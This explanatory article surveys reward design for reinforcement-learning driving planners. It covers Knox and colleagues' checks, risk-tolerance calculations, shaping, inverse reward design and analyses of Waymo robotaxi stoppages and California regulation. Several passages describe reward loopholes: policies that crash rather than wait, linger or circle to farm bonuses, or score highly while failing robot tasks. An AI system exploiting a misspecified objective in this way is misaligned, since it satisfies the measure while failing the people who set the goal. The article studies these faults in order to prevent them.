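| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive |

The preprint treats failing any of the first four as a fault and failing any of the rest as a warning. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), also counts missing outcomes as a fault.

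Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded behaviours that are usually part of good driving, such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight or not changing lane. These behaviours are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lane discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

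Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Distance from other vehicles is a fair measure of careful driving, but if the objective rewards it, a car can score well by hanging back when it should merge. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight used proxies like this, and none of the eight separated them from the outcomes the designers wanted.

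All ten papers left out at least one outcome that Knox and colleagues considered necessary, from a list that included the law, fuel, wear and passengers' experience. The researchers concede that this judgement is highly subjective. Only one paper described its learning problem completely, so they had to write to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

Rewarding outcomes can also fail to capture what engineers want. Suppose a reward gives credit for the share of the route completed, as CaRL's progress term does. A car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips but cancels the rest before setting off would both average 50 per cent. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second.

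### A crash or a parked car

The preference check needs only two drives and a calculator. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway with one that never moves. They assumed that nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, and they could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards. In seven, the crash scored higher. Five of the nine show how the results varied:

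| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout (2019) | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Two-level planner (2020) | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| LeTS-Drive, for driving in crowds (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| Crossing junctions with blocked views (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

In the first row, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002. In the third, the parked car loses thousands of points, mainly for not driving at its target speed. (The preprint prints the LeTS-Drive crash score as −515.71, but its own formula gives −2,342, which also matches the result it derives from that score.)

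The last two rewards rank the three drives correctly, so the next check is how much risk they tolerate. Let *p* be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = [*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)] / [*G*(success) − *G*(crash)]

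For the reward in the last row, *p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Driving scores higher than staying parked when the success rate is above this value, so a car that crashes on 16 per cent of its trips still scores higher than a parked one.

Distance makes this easier to compare with human driving. For each crash there are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If a full trip has length *L*,

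distance per crash = [*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5] × *L*

The junction crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km would score as well as one that stayed parked.

That calculation uses the 20-second limit for junctions with a clear view. When something blocks the view, the limit is 60 seconds, and a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, *p* falls to 0.65 and the distance to about 47 metres. Because the designers allowed more time at junctions with a blocked view, the reward discourages crashes less where crossing is more dangerous.

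LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest of the nine, at one crash per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, who would crash about once in 2,000 km. The comparison is loose, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police and cover all kinds of road, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. But these differences are far too small to explain a roughly 2,000-fold gap.

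Knox and colleagues suggest choosing an acceptable level of risk by expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, meaning the prevention of one expected death through many small reductions in risk, at $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving one second is worth about half a cent, which justifies an extra risk of death of about 1 in 2 billion. The planner in the blind-junction example accepted a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision to save one second. Even if only one collision in 1,000 were fatal, the planner would be accepting about 100 times too much risk. Expressing outcomes in money gives engineers a figure that other people can dispute, although it doesn't settle whose time and whose safety should count.

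### Rewards published since the survey

Some newer designs do better on the preference check, but their rewards still allow a lot of risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A parked car gets about zero. On these values alone, driving scores the same as staying parked when 29 per cent of trips succeed and the rest end in collisions with vehicles, or when 38 per cent succeed and the rest end in collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. The speed and progress rewards lower both figures. A separate limit on risk could still rule out such driving.

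*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives". An indifference point, where the planner scores two outcomes equally, would express that aim as a number. The first version of the paper's traffic-rule term gave the car a hint about how to stop by penalising it for failing to brake within fixed distances of a red light or crossing.

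Redundant terms can be harder to spot. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards both speed and distance along the lane, with a penalty for straying from the lane centre and a final reward or penalty. The speed and distance terms measure almost the same thing, because speed multiplied by time is distance. If rewards aren't discounted, a car that completes the route at 30 km/h earns the same total speed reward as one that completes it at 60 km/h, since it earns half as much per step for twice as many steps. The speed reward therefore encourages faster driving only if there is discounting or a time limit.

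The same design shows why a reward can pass the preference check on a short route and fail it on a long one. Distance and speed rewards grow with the length of the drive, while the crash penalty is fixed. If each metre earns 0.1 points and a crash loses 20, crashing halfway along a 300-metre route scores worse than parking (15 − 20 = −5), but crashing halfway along a 1-kilometre route scores better (50 − 20 = 30).

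*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards in use, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision. At 0.01 points per step and ten steps a second, a parked car would collect 6 points a minute. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many progress terms also reward driving away from the destination. They found nine publications with no comfort term and called for a framework for validating rewards.

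Automated methods for writing rewards have not removed such loopholes. In 20 robot-hand tasks, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 10.4 per cent of the rewards from the Eureka method and 4.7 per cent of those from URDP let the robot score highly while failing the task. These aren't driving tasks, and the paper proposes a rival method. The recent driving rewards show that the old faults persist, but there are too few examples to tell how common those faults are.

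### Checking a visibility reward and a stall penalty

A visibility reward encourages the planner to get a better view of the road, but the view is only a means to what passengers want, which is to cross the junction safely and without a long wait. The reward may also count the same benefit twice. With McGill and colleagues' risk measure, a better view already improves a plan's score, because empty sensor readings lower the estimated danger.

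A visibility bonus added at every step can reward the car for standing still. Suppose the bonus is 5 times the share of the hidden road the car can see. At ten steps a second, a car that stands for five seconds where it can see 60 per cent of that road earns 5 × 0.6 × 50 = 150 points. Giving the bonus only when the view improves stops the car from lingering, but it could then reverse, creep forward and collect the bonus again. Knox and colleagues illustrate the same kind of loophole with a car that drives in circles to collect a progress reward.

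A stall penalty is easier to justify as a measure of an outcome, because a car stopped in a junction can get hit and holds up other people. But the penalty usually applies when speed falls below some threshold, which is only a proxy for those harms. Other cost terms may already cover collision risk and the car's own lost time, so engineers can avoid counting these twice by limiting the stall penalty to the danger and delay that no other term covers.

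The penalty can also lead the planner to choose a crash if a collision ends the drive. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that crashes into a fixed obstacle because waiting behind it would accumulate a higher cost than the collision. With a penalty of 50 per second and a collision cost of 10,000, this happens once the expected wait exceeds 200 seconds. In reality, a crashed car would block the junction for much longer than a stalled one. Continuing the penalty after a crash, for as long as the wreck would stay there, removes the incentive to crash.

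*CRAFT* (2026), a method for further training of driving policies, handles part of this well. It penalises slow movement when the car should go, but only if the path ahead is clear, and penalises movement above a set speed when the car should stop. It also separates its frequent rewards for progress and rule-keeping from a rarer safety reward, which makes each easier to examine.

Engineers can test either term with pairs of drives where it's obvious which one is better. A car that pauses at an open junction when it can already see clearly should score lower than one that drives through. A car that waits four seconds for a pedestrian in the middle of a junction should score higher than one that squeezes past. Stopping before a railway line should score higher than stopping on it, even if both cars lose the same time. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this idea with a metric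 for how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. The metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Shaping still has its uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that it remains effective despite its drawbacks, which include trapping a car in the habit of following slow traffic. Knox and colleagues recommend forms of shaping that come with a guarantee, and cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The method in that paper, potential-based shaping, gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the car moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

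*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive of *N* steps, each potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

Σₜ γᵗ*F*ₜ = γᴺΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the first situation and *s*ₙ the last. If engineers set the potential to zero at the end of every drive, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the car does in between. Every policy that starts from the same situation gains or loses the same amount, so this total doesn't change which policy is best.

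For a visibility reward, the potential could be 5 times the share of the initially hidden road that the car can now see. With γ at 1, creeping forward until 60 per cent of that road is visible earns 3 points. Standing there earns nothing more, and reversing loses the 3 points. When the drive ends, the potential returns to zero and the car loses any of these points it still has. The early reward helps a policy learn to try creeping during training, but the car can't increase its total reward by creeping alone.

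This guarantee also limits what a potential-based reward can do. In the blind-junction example, waiting cost 5 and creeping cost 6 before the engineers added a visibility reward. The ordinary reward made the car creep, but a potential-based one would leave it at the line because it cannot change which manoeuvre is best over the whole drive. Engineers who think the car should creep there have to identify which outcome the original costs got wrong. For example, those costs may have left out the delay to the drivers behind.

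The cancellation also depends on summing points over the whole drive. If a planner sums points over only the next three seconds, the sum may end while the car is still at its viewpoint, so the 3 points remain and can change the planner's choice. The potential then acts as an estimate of how much easier the rest of the drive will be, and its usefulness depends on how accurate that estimate is.

Potential-based shaping is a poor way to penalize stalls. If the potential is −50 on a railway crossing, the car loses 50 points when it enters and regains them when it leaves. It also regains them if the drive ends on the rails, because the final potential must be zero. The penalty therefore doesn't change the total score even when the car stalls on the crossing, which is what it is meant to prevent. If standing on the rails is bad in itself, the penalty for it belongs in the main objective.

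### Would a strict collision penalty stop the car from moving?

The junction reward with the 110-metre indifference point has a collision penalty of 10. Engineers would have to raise the penalty to about 180,000 to move that point to one crash in 2,000 km. One objection is that a beginner policy crashes constantly, so under such a large penalty it would correctly learn not to drive and never get the practice it needs to improve.

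*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports that, under one training method, policies trained with a penalty for collisions and no reward for progress ended up driving at close to zero speed. Another reward, which did give credit for smooth driving, often produced overly conservative driving because its safety penalties were so large. We can infer little from the first result about a reward that also gives credit for arriving, but the second suggests that the problem can persist even with that credit.

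Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping with a guarantee. They also argue that no fixed lenient penalty solves the problem, because the right level of leniency depends on how well the car drives at the time. The junction reward makes this concrete. If a share *q* of trips ends in a crash, driving scores higher than parking only when the collision penalty is below (1.8 − 0.9*q*)/*q*:

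| Trips that end in a crash | Highest penalty at which the car still drives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 1,800 |
| 0.001% | 180,000 |

A penalty of 2.5 keeps a policy moving early in training, but under the same penalty a finished car that crashed on half its trips would still be rated acceptable. Knox and colleagues therefore propose starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, up to a value that engineers set in advance based on the risk people will accept. The smaller penalties are temporary shaping, and the final objective doesn't depend on them.

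They did not test this schedule, and a policy could learn behaviors under the lenient penalty that are hard to correct later. The argument about the final value still seems right. If a trained car stays parked under a penalty that correctly reflects the harm of a crash, the car isn't safe enough to drive, and lowering the penalty hides the problem without making the car safer.

### Tuning by trial and error

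Many engineers choose a reward, train a policy, watch it drive and adjust the reward's weights until they like the result. Designers of eight of the surveyed rewards described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight rewards had been designed this way.

Tuned weights can overfit to the scenes, learning algorithm and length of training that the engineers used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they tuned on. Leaving the reward fixed during this longer training is risky, because Pan and colleagues found that further training could lower performance on the real goal after an initial improvement. The Roach reward's poor results with larger training batches are at least consistent with such overfitting. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward favours the algorithm that the engineers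 used to tune it.

Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate in two situations. Engineers may freely tune a shaping term if they keep it separate from the main objective, because it is part of the training method. They may also change the objective itself when they learn something about what they want from watching the car. For example, an engineer who sees a car stop on tram tracks and realises that no term covers the danger should add one. Halving the collision penalty because the car is slow to set off, however, changes the definition of good driving to accommodate a planner that drives poorly.

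The two cases are easy to confuse when a deadline is close. Writing down the outcome each change is meant to produce helps engineers tell them apart, and so does keeping a set of test scenes that nobody looks at during tuning.

### Searching for flaws

Another approach is to treat the weights that engineers write down as evidence of what they want, instead of as the last word. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give its basic formula. Let *w* be the weights the engineers really want and *v* the weights they write after studying a set of training scenes. The probability that they write *v* is

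*P*(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β Σᵢ *R*ᵥᵥ(τᵢ))

where τᵢ is the trajectory that the written weights produce in scene *i*, *R*ᵥᵥ(τᵢ) is its reward under the weights they really want, and β reflects how skilful the engineers are. They are likely to write weights that produce good driving in the scenes they studied. The formula says nothing about how the weights perform anywhere else.

Suppose no training scene includes a railway crossing. True penalties of 0 and 50 for stopping on the rails would then explain the engineers' choice equally well. Software that initially assigned the two values equal probability would still do so, and could plan cautiously at a crossing even if the written penalty was 0.

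He and Dragan use this uncertainty to choose the next test. Their software looks for the scene where the engineers' answer should reveal most about the true weights. A crossing with a queue beyond it would show which value of the railway penalty is right, but an ordinary street would not, because both values produce the same driving there. The engineers see what the car does in the proposed scene and revise the weights. The software then updates its estimate of the true weights and proposes another scene.

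He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to get past other vehicles and traffic cones to reach the leftmost lane. The car's reward was made of six weighted features. They compared their method with choosing scenes at random and choosing the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts designed rewards over four rounds with each method. The rewards designed with He and Dragan's method led to the fewest violations in new scenes, judged by seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

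Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, two other vehicles on a fairly empty road were enough to make the car crash. Crowded scenes tended to repeat difficulties the experts had already dealt with. The result is promising but limited because all 14 experts came from the researchers' own institution and the other vehicles drove at constant speed. The method also needs a supply of realistic scenes, and in each round it has to solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate scene and set of weights. With 100 scenes and 500 sets of weights, that is 50,000 problems.

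Other software generates critical scenarios by varying the road users around the car until it fails, so engineers must first define failure. He and Dragan found scenes in which the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke none of their seven criteria, though the experts rated its driving as poor. A search for violations would have missed these scenes. This method is therefore better at finding crashes than driving that people would object to for subtler reasons.

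When any of these methods finds a failure, engineers must then check whether the objective caused it. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the drive with a version changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. Suppose a car has stopped in a junction with a clear exit, and the changed version drives on. Engineers recalculate the cost of both versions using the true positions of everything around the car. If stopping still has the lower cost, the objective is at fault. If driving on has the lower cost, either the planner never considered that option or its estimate of the scene was wrong, and changing a weight would not fix the cause.

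Engineers can also remove one term at a time and see what changes, but terms that interact make the results easy to misread. At the blind junction, with a visibility weight of 5 and a stall charge of 2 per second, the results are:

| Terms in the cost function | Cost of waiting | Cost of creeping | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both new terms | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| Without the visibility reward | 5 | 10 | Wait |
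| Without the stall charge | 5 | 3 | Creep |
| Without either | 5 | 6 | Wait |

Removing the visibility reward changes nothing, so an engineer might delete it as useless. Removing the stall penalty after that also changes nothing, so it looks useless too. Testing pairs of terms avoids this mistake, but a cost function with ten terms has 45 pairs, and a trained policy needs retraining for each. Engineers also have to judge every version by the same list of outcomes, kept separate from the cost function, because removing penalties usually improves the total whether or not the car drives better.

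## Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place

An engineer who has a car's logs can recalculate the cost of each manoeuvre it considered, but everyone else usually has only a bystander's video and a few sentences from the company. In 2025 and 2026, videos and news reports showed cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, standing beside railway tracks, on tram tracks and in the middle of junctions. None of these stops shows that Waymo's planner gives too little weight to avoiding such places, and in at least two cases the evidence suggests another cause.

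### Austin: past the crossing arm

On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped between the arm of a railway crossing and the tracks while a train went by. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said that the warning lights had only just started to flash and that the car could not stop before the arm without braking so hard that a vehicle behind might run into it. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* reports that Waymo said the car made a "controlled stop" more than 2.5 metres before the tracks. Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) from the nearest rail.

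A small difference in when the lights start to flash can greatly change how hard a car must brake. Suppose a car is doing 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and is 25 metres from the arm when the lights start. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops 5 metres past the arm. Stopping at the arm takes 3.6 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. If the car is 15 metres away when the lights start, stopping at the arm takes 6 m/s². The explanation that BGR reported includes neither the robotaxi's speed nor its distance from the arm, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would have had to brake.

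Waymo's explanation is unusual because it states a trade between two hazards. If the planner minimises a weighted sum, its choice implies

*w*(arm) < Δ*p* × *C* + Δ*d*

where *w*(arm) is the penalty for stopping past the arm, Δ*p* is the extra chance of a rear-end collision from braking harder, *C* is the cost of that collision and Δ*d* is the cost of the extra discomfort. Leave out the discomfort and let *C* be 10,000. If the planner put Δ*p* at 1 per cent, the penalty could be anything below 100. If it put Δ*p* at 0.01 per cent, the penalty must be below 1, which would be hard to defend at a railway crossing.

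The stop alone therefore isn't enough to infer the penalty. If no vehicle was close behind, the estimate of Δ*p* was wrong and the weights may have been fine. The planner may not have compared the two hazards, since a car with a fixed limit on braking, like Uber's test car in Tempe, could also end up past the arm. Driving across before the arm fell was another option, unless the planner ruled it out or never generated it.

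Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing. It also said its cars had passed more than 300 such crossings without trouble, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

### San Diego: reversing through a barrier

In November 2026, a Waymo stopped on the trolley tracks at County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego and then backed out through a lowered crossing gate. Reports differ on the day. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), a local report that draws on the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), the city's transit agency, gives Monday 16 November and is the more reliable source. Asianet Newsable gives Tuesday 17 November and adds that the car had apparently made a wrong turn, which neither MTS nor Waymo has confirmed.

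According to the Bosnian news site Mondo, station security staff told the San Diego broadcaster CBS8 that two passengers got out of a Waymo robotaxi when they saw the gates coming down. The empty car then reversed, breaking the gate and its own rear window. Nobody was hurt, and a Waymo employee later drove the car away.

MTS is investigating and says it is in contact with Waymo and the California Public Utilities Commission. MTS will also report the incident to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the incident. The public accounts don't show why the car stopped on the tracks, how close the train was, or whether the software or a remote worker chose to reverse.

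If the planner made that choice, its cost function had to weigh breaking the gate and a traffic rule against a possible collision with a train. Suppose the gate and window cost $10,000 to replace, and a train hitting the empty car would do $500,000 of harm, including injuries on the train. Reversing has the lower expected cost when the chance of a collision is above 10,000/500,000, or 2 per cent. If the two passengers were still inside, and each had a 10 per cent chance of dying in a collision, the official US value of a statistical life would add about $2.3 million to the harm. The threshold would then fall to about 0.35 per cent.

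A ranking of rules with human safety at the top leads to much the same decision without dollar figures, but a hard constraint against hitting any object would have kept the car on the rails. A collision term that counts every object alike would penalise a collision with a light wooden arm as heavily as one with a train, so the penalty has to depend on severity and the perception software has to recognise what the arm is.

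The planner also has to consider people who may be behind the car, such as passengers who have just got out. If a reversing car has a 1 per cent chance of hitting one of them, and a 10 per cent chance of killing the person it hits, the expected harm is $11,600, which is more than the damage to the gate and window.

If a train was coming, backing out was very likely the right decision, but that does little to explain why the car was on the tracks. If traffic was queued beyond the crossing, the car may have entered without room to leave it. If the car took a wrong turn, the route or the map may have been at fault.

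### San Francisco: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymos that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing and failed to cross. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo published its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), three days later. The company says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of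 dark signals, but it accepts that remote confirmation contributed.

A backlog of this kind can build up quickly, even if no car's cost function has changed. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 5. If an outage raises the number of requests to 25 a minute, the queue grows by 5 cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

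A heavier penalty for standing in a junction might not have helped these cars, because the planner can't choose to move on if the car has to wait for somebody to answer. The penalty could still affect where the car waits, and waiting behind the line is much better than waiting halfway across. Waymo didn't explain in its post why some cars stopped in the middle.

Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation, accepting delay for the sake of safety. It says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule that delays each car in a small fleet by a few seconds can block streets when hundreds of cars follow it at once. Waymo's remedy was to refine the checks and give its cars information about regional outages, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

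This may not be enough when the cars block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, published an analysis noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

### Culver City and the Fourth of July

In early March 2026, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly got stuck while turning right at Washington Boulevard and Robertson Boulevard in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Drivers behind them had to change lanes to get past. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that witnesses had filmed this for several days, that the cause was unclear and that Waymo had not replied to its questions.

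A random hardware failure would be unlikely to keep happening on the same turn, so something about the place probably mattered, such as the kerb, the signal timing, the pedestrians or the car's map. A badly balanced cost function could also fail at only one junction, because the weight at which a car changes its manoeuvre differs between junctions. Outsiders could narrow down the cause by comparing many videos. If the cars stalled only when people stood near the kerb, perception or prediction would be the more likely cause, while stalls on an empty street would suggest a problem with the map or a fixed rule.

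The Fourth of July stoppages are easier to separate from the planner. After San Francisco's fireworks, a number of Waymos apparently ran out of battery in traffic that barely moved for hours. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes cars stopped in the road and in crowded junctions until Waymo staff and the fire department could reach them. No cost function can move a car without power, so if the account is right, the decisions to examine are how much Waymo charged each car before sending it out and when it called the car back.

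### Records that would tell the causes apart

Each stoppage has several possible explanations, and different records would test them.

| Possible cause | How it could stop a car | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception or prediction | The car detects an obstacle that isn't there, or expects one to move into its path | Raw sensor data beside the software's list of objects and forecasts |
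| Map or route | The car expects a lane, signal or turn that has changed | The map and route it was using, compared with the street |
| Remote assistance | The car waits for an answer, or receives a wrong one | Times and contents of requests and replies |
| Hardware | A battery, sensor or brake fails | Charge levels and fault codes |
| Fallback rule | A fault or timeout triggers an automatic stop | The rule that took control, and when |
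| Cost function | Stopping has a lower cost than a better manoeuvre | All candidate trajectories, with the value of every term |

Map errors are a serious alternative explanation for robotaxi failures near railways. In January 2026, a Waymo drove along light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and its passenger jumped out. Waymo did not give a cause. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* cites Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, who noted nearby construction and that the rail line was less than a year old. SlashGear suggests that the car's map was out of date, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

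Investigators can save time by checking the hardware and fallback records first, since these may show that the planner wasn't in control. If it was in control, they can check how it represented the scene before recalculating any costs.

Even Waymo's full logs may not contain a list of costs, because a generative model produces the trajectories and the rewards are used in training. Its engineers might have to replay the scene in simulation and score the alternatives with the training reward. An outsider who infers weights from a video may be describing numbers that the car never calculated.

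### What regulators require

By August 2023, San Francisco officials knew of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) adds that neither Waymo nor Cruise, another operator, disclosed its own count.

California has since tightened its rules. Regulations approved on 28 April 2026 require companies to report system failures, hard braking and "vehicle immobilizations". Companies must also respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An incident in Austin that spring had shown the need for such rules. A Waymo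 stopped across a road and delayed crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car.

A count of immobilizations will miss some dangerous stalls because the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the term narrowly. An immobilization is a stop in an active travel lane after which a driverless car cannot continue, so somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. This would include a car with a flat battery, but not one that blocked a San Francisco junction for ten minutes and drove on after a remote assistant's confirmation, because an assistant who only gives advice isn't a remote driver.

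The same regulations define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Fallback stops are usually meant to reach this condition. The definition doesn't specify a safe place to stop, but stopping on a railway line would hardly reduce the risk of a crash.

Some of the required records will also do little to explain a stall. The deployment part of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies applying to deploy cars in the state to report every immobilization from the previous 12 months. The rules also define a data recorder that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision. If a car stands on the rails for a minute before it hits a gate, the recording won't cover the decision to stop there. A stall without a collision may leave no such recording.

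The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it can request specific information about incidents on public roads. It could use that power to obtain logs of remote requests or of the alternatives the planner considered. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, police officers have been able to issue a notice since 1 July 2026 when they see an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

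The DMV's toughest recent action against Waymo concerns cars that kept going. On 11 November 2026, it barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's statement, which cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called them an imminent hazard. The DMV's regulations reserve that term for conditions with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue before an investigation is complete. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November and that, the next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the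 problem, and the company has also suspended freeway rides in other states. The restriction has no direct connection with the San Diego stop, which happened on a city street five days after it was imposed.

Waymo had already recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June because some had driven into active construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). The recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, is the closest to an official admission that the software had the wrong priorities. It describes software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the zone. The "and/or" leaves open whether the cars misjudged the danger or never detected it. If Waymo responds by penalising entry into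 closures more heavily, its engineers will need to check what the cars do instead, because a car that avoids a closure but finds no gap in the next lane may stop in live freeway traffic.
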